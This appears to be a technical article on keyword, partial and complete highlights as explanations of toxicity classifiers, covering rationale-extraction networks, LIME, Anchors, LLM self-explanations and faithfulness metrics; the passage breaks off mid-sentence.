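# Keyword, minimal and complete highlights as explanations of text classifiers

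## Three styles of highlight and the case for each

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as toxic or acceptable. Most classifiers first output a number. For a comment on a discussion site, this score is typically between 0 and 1, and the site's operator chooses a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. A score of 0.9 doesn't show a moderator which part of the comment produced it, so developers often add an explanation by marking some of the comment's words in color. The set of marked words is a highlight. Researchers also call it a rationale or a mask.

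Formally, a highlight of an n-word text is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each marked word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treat it as an incomplete description of how a model reached one decision. A highlight shows which words mattered but not how the model combined them, and it may reveal little about how the classifier will label the next comment.

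Suppose a classifier labels this invented comment toxic:

> You are a clown. The date in paragraph two is wrong. Nobody with a working brain would write this.

The 19-word comment consists of an insult, a factual correction and another insult. The table shows how three styles of highlight mark it. Density is the number of marked words divided by the total number of words, and a highlight with low density is called sparse.

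| Style | What it marks | Marked words in the example | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every passage that counts as evidence for the decision | "You are a clown"; "Nobody with a working brain would write this" | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Partial | Only the passage that best supports the decision alone | "You are a clown" | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Keyword | Single words that carry a high fixed weight wherever they occur | "clown" | 1 of 19 (5%) |

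The names come from *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), which compared the three styles in an experiment with people. The full highlights came from a neural network trained to mark all toxic content. A partial highlight kept only the passage from which the network could best predict the comment's toxicity. The keyword highlights came from a separate, much simpler model, so the marked words did not necessarily match the reasons for the score shown. Carton and colleagues included the partial style to test whether people need only enough evidence to justify a decision, and the keyword style to test whether the more elaborate method was worth using.

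The keyword style misses the second insult, "Nobody with a working brain would write this", because no word in it is offensive in itself. The style can just as easily flag harmless text, since a list that contains "clown" will also mark the word in a remark about a children's party.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The three styles differ in several ways at once, not only in how much text they mark. Researchers who overlook this when comparing them can attribute a result to the wrong feature.

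One such respect is sensitivity to context, meaning that whether a word is marked depends on the other words in the same text. Full and partial highlights have this property, and keyword highlights lack it, which can make them less accurate. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, compared automatic highlights with passages that crowd-workers had marked, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both marking the right characters and missing few of them. A simple look-up list scored 41, and the best context-sensitive model scored 63. However, a better list did much better in an earlier competition on closely related data, which Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*. That list included only words that were frequent inside toxic passages and not outside them, and it scored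 65, against 71 for the winning system.

Completeness is how much of the evidence in the text the highlight covers. It differs from density, which is how much of the text is highlighted, so a complete highlight can be very sparse if the text contains little abuse. If the example comment also included 300 words of polite discussion about dates, its complete highlight would still be the same 12 words, fewer than 4 in every 100. Evidence is often sparse in real posts too. In the vast majority of posts in the 2022 data, the passages that most annotators agreed on covered less than 20% of the text.

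The last property is the unit a highlight marks, which may be a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. People differ on this even when they agree about what is offensive. In the competition data, most toxic passages were single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot", so a context-sensitive highlight can look the same as a keyword highlight. The students who marked up comments for *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) tended to mark whole phrases, including words that contributed little to the insult. The choice of unit greatly affected how good a keyword method appeared. It found only 12% of the individual words the students had marked but overlapped with 70% of the passages.

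Confusion over these properties is one reason "minimal" is ambiguous in this literature. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024) prompts a language model for the toxic passages in a text, each as small as possible. Each highlighted passage should then be minimal, but the highlights together should be complete. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also aims for sparse highlights, but ones made of consecutive fragments instead of single words.

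### Sparse highlights and minimal justifications

A keyword highlight usually marks the fewest words of the three, but those words may not be enough to justify the classifier's decision. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a definition for checking this. Let f(S) be the classifier's score when it receives only the words in the set S, with neutral filler in place of the rest, and let τ be the threshold for the decision. The set S is sufficient if f(S) ≥ τ. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set of words taken from it also reaches τ.

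In an invented example, the threshold is 0.5 and the whole comment scores 0.95. "You are a clown" scores 0.80 alone, the closing insult scores 0.65, and the word "clown" scores 0.30. The keyword highlight fails as a justification because a classifier that received only that word would not flag the comment. The partial highlight, "You are a clown", succeeds. It may not be strictly minimal, since "You clown" might have been enough, but keeping the passage whole makes it easier to read.

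Evidence from medicine also suggests caution about very short highlights. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) examined cancer pathology reports in which human-marked passages covered roughly 4% of the text. Models trained only on those passages performed far worse than models trained on full reports, and far worse than models trained on the reports with those passages removed. This test differs somewhat from Carter's, which showed fragments to a finished model instead of training new models on them. Even so, a passage that satisfies an expert may contain too little information for a classifier.

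Carter and colleagues also show how minimal justifications relate to complete ones. Their procedure finds one sufficient set of words, masks it, and searches the rest for another, until the remaining words no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review it found three sets, each enough for the model to predict a positive rating for aroma. In the example comment, with the scores above, it would find one set in each insult. Showing one of these sets resembles a partial highlight. Showing all of them comes close to a full one, but leaves out the words that remain when the procedure stops, which could easily include a mild insult.

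### Surrounding words and the preceding conversation

The "context" in "context-sensitive" means the other words in the same text, whereas moderators often use the word to mean the conversation that came before. "Great argument!" is a compliment in most threads but sarcastic in reply to a comment that calls someone "inherently stupid".

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, estimated how often the surrounding conversation changes whether people judge a comment toxic. Two separate groups of crowd-workers judged the same 250 Wikipedia comments, and only one group could see the previous comment and the discussion title. The verdicts differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only by the group that saw the conversation, and four only by the group that did not. The 5.2% figure is rough, because each group gave only three judgments per comment, so one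 person could change a verdict. Most of the toxicity datasets the paper surveyed had been labeled without the conversation. All three styles of highlight are equally limited here, because a highlight confined to one comment cannot mark evidence in another.

### The case for minimal highlights

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made the original argument for brevity: a model should justify its prediction with short, coherent pieces of the input that are enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction. If a model gives a beer five stars for its look, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" should be enough to explain the rating. A reader can quickly read the phrase and judge whether it supports the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to moderation when the rules forbid any personal attack, since one clear violation is enough to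 decide the case and further examples only add reading time.

Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is easy to interpret, but did not test this on readers. They judged their highlights mainly by precision, the share of marked words that fell in the right sentences. For the look of a beer, their best model reached 96% precision while marking 14% of the text. Precision is a natural measure for a minimal highlight, but it does not penalize leaving out relevant passages.

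People who mark evidence by hand often leave some out as well. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compiled *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing highlights, and found that human-marked evidence was generally sufficient for a judgment but not necessarily complete. For several datasets, they had to commission new annotations to obtain all the evidence. They also proposed measuring sufficiency by how far a model's probability for its prediction falls when it receives only the marked words, and completeness by how far it falls when those words are removed.

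### The case for complete highlights

In 2018 Carton and colleagues objected that sufficiency is the wrong goal for moderation because text can be redundant. When either of two passages would justify the decision, a method penalized for every marked word gains nothing by marking both. In the example comment, it can leave out either insult without making the prediction worse, even though both are equally part of the comment.

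They argued that minimal highlights would harm both moderators and commenters. Moderators need to see everything objectionable in a comment to reach a fair overall decision, and a minimal highlight shows them only part of it. Someone whose comment was removed, and who sees only "You are a clown" in red, may reasonably conclude that the rest was acceptable, delete those four words and repost the remainder, only to have it removed again.

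Jacovi and Goldberg help explain the author's mistake. People attribute a purpose to a highlight. They may take it for a summary the model made before deciding, or for an attempt to justify a decision it had already made. A partial highlight is a fair justification but a poor summary, and the red marking doesn't show which it is meant to be.

If a comment contains a single attack, the complete and partial highlights may be identical. Carton and colleagues had students mark up comments, and 29% of those with at least one attack contained more than one. The sample was stratified, so the share in ordinary traffic could differ. In the news-site comments that Pavlopoulos and others annotated in 2022, most posts had at most one passage that annotators agreed was toxic. The argument for completeness therefore concerns a minority of abusive comments, though these may be the ones in which a moderator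 has the most to weigh.

Carton and colleagues cautioned that a highlight gives a model another way to be wrong and may make people overconfident in its predictions. They wrote that experiments with people were needed to determine whether complete highlights serve moderators and authors better.

### What moderators, authors and developers need

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow once we know who will use the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses: taking advice from a model, disputing its decision and debugging it. In moderation, these correspond fairly well to the moderator, the post's author and the classifier's developer.

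A moderator wants to find the objectionable parts of a long post quickly and then accept or reject the classifier's verdict. The organizers of the 2021 competition gave this as the reason for the task, and the 2022 paper adds that moderators prefer such marking to an unexplained score. Any style of highlight has limited use, however, because some 5,000 of the roughly 11,000 toxic posts in the 2022 data had no passage that a majority of annotators marked. One of these was a complaint about people from Portland moving to California and ruining the culture, where the hostility lies in the message as a whole. A moderator who skips unmarked text will miss such posts.

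Comment authors need to know everything they would have to change. They also need grounds for an appeal, either that the model ignored words that made the comment more acceptable or that the marked words do not justify the outcome. Such an appeal makes sense only if the highlight is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model used. A highlight can instead be merely plausible, meaning it matches what people would have marked.

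For a developer, a plausible but unfaithful highlight is worse than no highlight, because it hides the faults the developer is looking for. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) reports that, for nearly all the classifiers tested, the word "Muslims" was enough to produce a verdict of hate speech, even in neutral text, while "women" had a much weaker effect. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports a similar weakness in argument classifiers, which tend to rely on topic vocabulary instead of the structure of an argument. A minimal sufficient highlight exposes this kind of error well, since for the hate speech classifiers it would contain only the group's name. In a complete highlight, the name might be hard to notice among genuine insults. A keyword highlight drawn from a separate model would reflect that model instead of the developer's classifier.

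### The Wikipedia comments

Much of the research on highlights for toxic text relies on one set of comments, which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) introduced in *Ex Machina*. They started with 63 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015, and had crowd-workers label 115,737 of them. At least ten people judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment.

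Attacks are rare on Wikipedia, so the sample deliberately over-represents them. Among 37,611 comments chosen at random, a majority of annotators saw an attack in only 0.9%. Users blocked for personal attacks wrote the other 78,126 comments around the time of their block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The overall rate was 11.7%. Agreement between annotators was modest, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

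This disagreement affects what a classifier's score means. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the majority verdict and others on the share of annotators who saw an attack. A score of 0.7 from the first group means a 70% probability that most annotators would see an attack, while the same score from the second is a prediction that 70% of them would. All these classifiers used only the text of the comment, not the earlier conversation or the author's history.

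The dataset also accompanied the release of Perspective, a public service that became the best-known toxicity classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of operation. The dataset's comments and labels remain public.

Those labels apply to whole comments and do not identify the offending words. For their 2018 paper, Carton and colleagues therefore had 40 undergraduates mark the personal attacks in 1,089 of the comments, with about four students per comment, and kept the words that a majority had marked. On the same scale, the students' agreement was 0.53 on whether a comment contained an attack and 0.41 on which words belonged to it. Some of the difference was a matter of taste, such as whether to include an article or an adverb.

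## Producing keyword, partial and full highlights

Because the Wikipedia labels apply to whole comments, a method that learns from them must find the offending words without any examples of correct highlights. A developer can build the highlighting into the classifier or add it afterwards. This choice affects whether a reader can take the highlighted words as the reason for the score.

### Keyword highlights

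The simplest method uses a bag-of-words logistic regression, a classifier that ignores word order and gives every word one fixed weight. The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the words in each training comment, discarding their order.
2. Fit one weight for each word and one constant, called the bias, so that the classifier's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.
3. Choose a cutoff and list every word whose weight exceeds it.
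4. In a new comment, mark every word on the list.

To score a comment, the classifier adds the bias to the weights of the words present and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the bias is −3, "idiot" has a weight of +4, and all other words have a weight of zero. "You are an idiot" then has a sum of 1 and a probability of 0.73. "I was an idiot to miss that" gets the same probability and has the same word marked, although it insults only its author. In a real classifier, "you" and "I" would also have weights, which might separate the two scores a little, but the weight of "idiot" would still exceed the cutoff in both comments.

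The logistic regression classifies almost as well as a neural network. In 2018, Carton and colleagues tested it on the Wikipedia comments alongside a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. The logistic regression labeled 94% of comments correctly and the network 95%. Most comments contain no attack, so F1 is more informative than accuracy. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The logistic regression had an F1 of 0.74 and the network 0.78.

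An operator could therefore use the logistic regression for both the score and the highlight, and the marked words would be the ones that raised the score most. In their 2020 experiment, however, Carton and colleagues showed keyword highlights from the logistic regression next to the neural network's score. The two models can disagree, so the network may give "Nobody with a working brain would write this" a high score while the logistic regression marks nothing in it. A moderator who doesn't know that the marks and the score come from different models will see no apparent reason for the score.

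A learned word list also reflects the peculiarities of its training data. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They found 25 words that refer to groups, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", among the model's most heavily weighted words. A keyword highlight from such a model could mark "muslim" in a news report about a mosque.

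### Networks that select words and then predict

Lei and colleagues built highlighting into the classifier by training two neural networks together. The selector processes the whole text and gives each word a probability of being in the highlight. The predictor receives only the highlighted words and produces the score. The training data contain labels for the texts but no highlights, so the selector learns to highlight the words that help the predictor reach the right label.

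With no other constraint, the selector could mark everything. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, therefore includes a charge for length and another for fragmentation:

loss = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of marked words) + λ₂ × (number of breaks)

A break is a point where the highlighting starts or stops, so the last term favors phrases over scattered words. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂, the penalties for each highlighted word and each break.

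The example comment from the previous section shows that this loss strongly discourages marking redundant evidence only when one passage is nearly enough by itself. In one of their models, Carton and colleagues used penalties equivalent to 0.0006 per word and 0.0012 per break. Suppose the correct label is 1, "You are a clown" alone scores 0.80, and the two insults together score 0.95. Adding the closing insult reduces the squared error from 0.04 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.0375. Its eight words and one extra break add only 0.006 in penalties, so the loss is lower with both insults marked. If "You are a clown" alone scored 0.93, the squared error would drop by only about 0.0024, so the loss would be lower with the closing insult unmarked, which gives a minimal highlight.

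Training the selector takes an extra step because each word is either marked or not, and ordinary gradient methods cannot adjust such a choice gradually. Lei and colleagues draw a selection at random from the selector's probabilities, compute its loss, and shift the probabilities away from selections with a high loss. They tried one selector that decides on each word separately and another that considers its earlier choices. The second can learn to continue a phrase or to avoid marking a word it has already marked elsewhere.

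The main attraction of this design is that the predictor can use only the marked words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It contrasts such classifiers with models that were not designed to be explainable and have explanations added afterwards.

The guarantee is limited because the selector has processed the whole text and can encode its verdict in its choice of highlight. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives an example from beer reviews in which the selector includes a period in the highlight for positive reviews and leaves it out for negative ones. The predictor can then learn that a period means "positive", although periods have no such meaning in the data. Even if the selector chose words at random, the predictor could reach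 very high accuracy from spurious patterns in the selections. In moderation, a highlighted comma might determine the predictor's score without showing the moderator what is wrong with the comment.

### An adversary for complete highlights

To obtain full highlights, Carton and colleagues added a third network in 2018, which they called an adversary. It receives the words that the selector left unmarked and learns to predict the label from them. The selector's loss gains a fourth term:

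λ₃ × (adversary's score for the unmarked words − its score for a blank comment)²

If the unmarked words contain no evidence, the adversary can do no better than with a blank comment, and the penalty is close to zero. An unmarked insult raises the adversary's score and therefore the penalty.

Suppose the selector marks only "You are a clown", and the adversary gives the remaining text a score of 0.65. If a blank comment scores 0.05, the penalty is 0.36, since Carton and colleagues set λ₃ to 1. In this version they raised the penalty per word to 0.0015, which also raised the penalty per break to 0.003, but marking the closing insult would still add only 0.015 to these penalties. Training therefore strongly favors including both insults.

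The selector removes many words from toxic comments and few from harmless ones, so the adversary could learn to predict the label by counting gaps. It would then give a heavily masked comment a high score whatever text remained, which would make it useless. Carton and colleagues prevent this by swapping masks between comments while the adversary trains. They order each batch of comments by toxicity and give each comment a 50% chance of receiving the mask of its counterpart at the other end of the order. The most toxic comment may then receive the mask of the least toxic one, and the number of gaps no longer predicts the label. Every comment keeps its own label, so the swap does not teach the adversary anything false, although it may slow the training.

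Carton and colleagues also set the bias of the predictor's final layer to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, so that the predictor gives a score of 0.05 when the selector marks nothing. In this network, the output for an empty highlight depends only on that bias. The usual random starting values give an output of about 0.5, which is far too high for a harmless comment. The selector would then need to mark some harmless words to lower the score.

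Setting the initial bias by hand improved both the loss and the match with the students' marks. The network could in theory learn a suitable bias, but the starting value affected the results even late in training. Setting it by hand makes sense for personal attacks because most comments contain none. The method does not carry over directly to the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues studied, because a review with no marked words has no equally natural rating.

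A low default also means that the network supports a high score with the passages it marks and a low score by marking little or nothing, as Carton and colleagues noted in 2020. A moderator who sees an unmarked comment cannot tell from the lack of highlights whether the comment is harmless or the selector missed something.

### Partial highlights and the redundancy test

Carton and colleagues made partial highlights from the full ones, without training a separate model. When a full highlight contained several passages, they ran the predictor on each one alone and kept the passage that led to the most accurate prediction. They left full highlights with only one passage unchanged.

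The researchers knew the correct toxicity of each comment in their experiment. On a live site, nobody knows it in advance, so an operator would need another rule, such as keeping the passage whose score is closest to that of the full highlight.

The selector without an adversary already trains for brevity, but its highlights may still need this cutting step. In 2018, Carton and colleagues noticed that this selector recovered more of the students' marks than a minimal highlight should, so they tested its highlights for redundancy. For each highlight with several passages, they removed each passage in turn, ran the predictor on all the others, and recalculated the training objective.

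In the model without an adversary, removing a passage improved the objective 65% of the time, so by the model's own standard most of its separate passages were unnecessary. Yet removal made the objective worse on average, because losing one of the other 35% could damage the prediction badly. Carton and colleagues concluded that the selector was hedging against uncertainty. With the penalties they used, marking an unnecessary four-word phrase in the middle of a comment worsens the objective by about 0.005, while a badly wrong prediction can worsen it by nearly 1.

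With the adversary, the share of removable passages fell to 47%. Some passages that were redundant for the predictor were now worth marking, because leaving them unmarked would help the adversary. The comparison is rough because the two models had different objectives and different penalties per marked word.

A developer also could not necessarily delete 65% of the passages at once. If either of two insults is enough for the prediction, the test counts both as removable, but deleting both would leave no evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to call a highlight minimal merely because its model was trained with a length penalty. A developer who wants a minimal highlight has to check each passage, as the procedure for partial highlights does.

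### Explaining a finished classifier

Many operators already have a classifier and do not want to train another. They can estimate which words matter by changing the text and seeing how the score changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method of this kind that works with any classifier because it needs only the inputs and outputs.

LIME treats a text as a set of words, each present or absent. It creates many variants by deleting random words, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then chooses K words, a number set by the developer, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which of these words are present. Each word's weight in this model estimates how much the word raises or lowers the score in this text. A highlight marks the words with large positive weights.

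Deleting many words at once helps detect redundant evidence. If a method deletes only "clown" from the example comment, the score may barely change, because the closing insult is still there. LIME also produces variants that lack both insults, so both can receive positive weights. LIME can approach a full highlight if K is large enough, but it marks individual words and may leave gaps within a phrase.

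LIME can reveal serious faults that high accuracy conceals. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction largely to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to rely on the format of the messages.

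LIME's linear model adds up a separate contribution from each word, so it handles combinations poorly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show a review in which "not" receives a positive weight because it occurs in "not bad". A reader might wrongly expect "not" to count as positive elsewhere, such as in "not good".

An anchor is a rule instead of a set of weights. In this example, the rule is that the classifier will predict a positive review in at least 95% of variants of the text that keep the words "not" and "bad". The method creates these variants by replacing other words with words of the same part of speech, favoring words with similar meanings.

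The search starts with an empty rule. At each step it adds words to form candidate rules and keeps the several that make the prediction most stable, so one poor early choice does not ruin the result. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many runs of the classifier, so the method concentrates its samples on the leading candidates. Among the rules that reach 95% stability with high confidence, it selects the one that applies to the most variants.

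An anchor closely resembles Carter and colleagues' minimal sufficient set, but Anchors checks many realistic variants of the text instead of a single version with neutral filler. Both methods can leave out a second insult if the first is enough for the prediction. Anchors tends to find short rules because a rule with fewer words usually applies to more texts, but it cannot check every combination of words, so it may not find the shortest rule.

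Some methods score whole phrases. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* why adding up word scores is not enough, using the phrase "not interesting" in a negative review. The negative meaning belongs to the whole phrase, but a method that deletes one word at a time treats "interesting" as evidence of a negative opinion because deleting it makes the review less negative.

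Their method, sampling and occlusion, scores a phrase in three steps. A language model first generates plausible alternatives for the words around the phrase. For each version, the method then measures how far the classifier's output falls when padding replaces the phrase. Finally, it averages these falls:

importance of phrase p = average of [output with p − output without p]

The method repeats this for individual words and progressively longer phrases, and arranges the results as a tree. To turn the tree into a highlight, a developer still has to choose which level to show and how high a score must be for a word or phrase to be highlighted.

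Averaging over different surroundings gives each word a score that approximates its effect regardless of its neighbors, much like a keyword weight. This blurs the distinction between keyword and context-sensitive highlights. Unlike the weights of a separate logistic regression, the score describes the classifier that made the decision.

Kennedy and colleagues used this property. They averaged each word's scores across many posts and found group names such as "muslim" and "jews" among the 20 most important words for BERT, a pretrained transformer they had fine-tuned to detect hate speech. To measure the resulting errors, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 group words, which they assumed contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT wrongly flagged about 22% of the articles.

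They then used the explanations to change the classifier. During training, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to α times the sum of the squared importance scores of the group words. For comparison, they deleted the group words from all the texts. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the Gab posts.

| Version of BERT | F1 for hate speech | News articles classified correctly |
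|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 78% |
| Group words deleted | 0.63 | 90% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 0.70 | 83% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 0.67 | 90% |

Deleting the words reduced false alarms but made the classifier worse at finding hate speech, which often depends on what a post says about a group. The strong penalty reduced false alarms by the same amount with little loss in performance. The other versions differ in F1 by no more than the variation between runs. After the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important to the classifier, and "muslim" fell by more than 1,800 places in the ranking. A highlight of the corrected classifier would therefore be more likely to mark the hostile statement than the name of its target.

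### Asking a language model to mark the text

A general-purpose language model can classify a comment and mark the evidence for its decision without special training. The prompt can specify whether to mark every abusive passage, only the strongest one or only offensive words. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) requires a reason, the exact text and a category for each marked passage, or span.

Converting the answer into a highlight is hard because a language model produces new text and has no built-in way to point to its input. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three approaches. In tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the relevant passages. In indexing, it gives the start and end positions of each passage. In matching, it quotes each passage, and a program searches for the quotation in the original.

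Tagging gave the most consistent results across four tasks, none of which involved toxicity. Indexing did badly because language models count characters poorly. In finding names of people, places and organizations, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 83 out of 100 with tagging and 28 with indexing. Inserting position numbers into the text raised the indexing score to 70, but may make the text harder for the model to process.

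Matching uses less output than tagging but has two weaknesses. First, language models tend to correct spelling and punctuation as they copy, and a corrected quotation may not match the original. This could easily affect moderation, since some users deliberately misspell insults to avoid filters. Second, a quotation such as "clown" is ambiguous if the word occurs twice. Asking the model to specify which occurrence it was quoting improved scores by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial task with many repeated phrases, but made no clear difference where repetition was rare.

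Semin and colleagues solved the copying problem with a method called LogitMatch. While the model is quoting a passage, LogitMatch allows only continuations that occur in the original text. This requires direct control over how the model generates text, so the method suits models that operators run themselves.

A correctly located passage may still have had no influence on the decision. The order of the request matters here. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes prompts that ask for the prediction first from those that ask for the explanation first. An explanation given after the prediction can be an after-the-fact justification. One given before it can influence the prediction, but the model still has access to the whole comment, unlike the predictor in Lei and colleagues' design.

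One way to test such explanations is to change the text as the explanation suggests and see whether the model's answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) calls this a self-consistency check and recommends running it in a new chat session. In the original session, the model might change its answer only because the earlier request implied a different one.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied the check to two versions of Tulu 2, an older model. They asked each version for the most important word in a text, then replaced that word with a redaction mark. The prediction changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the task and model size.

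These figures are low partly because often no single word is decisive. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the one with the largest effect on the model's probability. On a sample of social media posts, redacting that word changed the smaller model's prediction 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model had named. The model therefore found a decisive word about a third as often as the search did. Training on the words from the search raised the smaller model's result on the same task to 30%. It also helped in most other settings, including when the models could name any number of words.

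Newer models have produced more encouraging results. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, on film reviews and on news articles about forced labor. They masked the marked words step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. The words the models marked were at least as influential as those people marked. Two methods that calculate importance from the model's internal computations were worse at finding the first few influential words, partly because they often gave high scores to formatting and to the hidden marker at the start of the text.

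However, this comparison favored the models' own marks. A language model marks words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by their measured effect on the prediction, which is also what the test measures. When they masked the words in random order, the effect was weaker. They also requested explanations only for correct answers, so the results do not show how well the marks explain mistakes, which is when a moderator most needs them.

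An explanation can also match human judgment without matching the model's decision process. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, found this in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They had more success asking for a counterfactual, an edited version of the text that would receive a different label. The edited words can serve as a highlight, and running the model on the new version shows whether the label changes.

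*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models' edits change the models' own decisions more often and increasingly target the evidence people would mark. Using rationales in the prompt to guide the edits made them smaller and more similar to human marks, but the edits changed the decision less often. A developer who chose between the prompts by how sensible the highlights looked would therefore have chosen the less faithful one.

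These tests may not suit language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to the same text, and that removing a comma can sometimes change its answer. A changed prediction after a deletion therefore does not prove that the deleted word mattered. Developers can reduce this problem by repeating each test and comparing the result with the effect of deleting random words. They could also adapt the older design by using one request to mark the passages and another, in a new session, to classify the text from those passages alone.

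## Checking highlights before showing them to people

A developer can check highlights automatically before moderators see them. One approach tests faithfulness by deleting words from the text, running the classifier again and measuring how far its probability falls. Another tests plausibility by comparing the highlight with the words people marked in the same text. The results often disagree, and both depend on choices that have little to do with the highlight's quality.

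### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual deletion test produces two numbers. DeYoung and colleagues define both in terms of p, the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the whole text:

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(marked words only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the marked words)

A good sufficiency score is close to zero, which means the marked words alone lead to almost the same prediction as the full text. A good comprehensiveness score is high, which means little evidence remains outside the highlight. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a higher score means a less sufficient highlight, and some papers reverse the scale.

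The example comment is again "You are a clown. The date in paragraph two is wrong. Nobody with a working brain would write this." Suppose a new classifier, more confident than the earlier one, gives it a 0.99 probability of being toxic. The classifier gives 0.90 to the first insult alone, 0.88 to the second alone and 0.05 to a comment with neither. The word "clown" alone scores 0.60, and the comment without that word scores 0.90. The sentence about the date doesn't affect any of these scores.

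| Highlight | p(marked words only) | p(text without them) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Partial | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Keyword | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The partial highlight nearly justifies the decision by itself, but removing it hardly changes the prediction because the closing insult is still there. Its comprehensiveness is therefore almost as low as the keyword highlight's, and only the sufficiency score distinguishes the two, showing that the partial highlight is a much better justification. Sufficiency barely differs between the partial and full highlights, so a developer needs both scores to tell the three styles apart.

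The minimal and complete highlights differ only because the comment repeats its evidence. If the commenter had left out the closing insult, the whole comment would score 0.90, and both highlights would be "You are a clown", with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.85.

Only 29% of the attacking comments that Carton and colleagues' students marked contained more than one attack, so an average over many comments can hide the weakness of partial highlights. If 29% of attacking comments scored like the example and the rest like the version with one insult, average comprehensiveness would be 0.64 for partial highlights and 0.88 for full highlights. Reporting the comments with several attacks separately would be more informative.

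Repeated evidence can also lower the comprehensiveness of human marks. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied both measures to human marks from six datasets, including the students' marks on Wikipedia comments. In one comment, an angry question about a deleted festival page, the students missed the second of two attacks. The words they marked were entirely sufficient, but removing them lowered the probability by only 0.001.

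Neither measure penalizes marking too much. If a blank comment scores 0.05, a highlight that covers the entire example comment gets 0 and 0.94, the same as the full highlight. Density is 100% for the entire comment and 63% for the full highlight, so a developer should report it alongside the other two measures. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also defines sparsity as 1 minus density. For methods that score every word instead of marking some of them, the paper describes using the Gini index, which is 0 when importance is spread evenly and 1 when a single word has all of it.

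Density figures are comparable only if researchers count the same way. The students' marks covered 19% of the words in an average comment but 35% in an average attack, because harmless comments had almost no marks. Figures also differ for HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab in which annotators marked the evidence for hateful and offensive labels. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the marks cover 15.7% of the text, while *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* gives 19%.

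### How the classifier affects the scores

A score can also reflect the classifier's default prediction more than the highlight's quality. For example, the students rightly marked nothing in the harmless Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier predicts "no attack" for both this comment and a blank text, so the empty highlight has nearly perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, but neither score shows whether the highlight is good.

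Carton, Rathore and Tan correct for this with a baseline, N, which is the probability for the whole text minus the probability for an empty one. With sufficiency defined as above, their correction amounts to:

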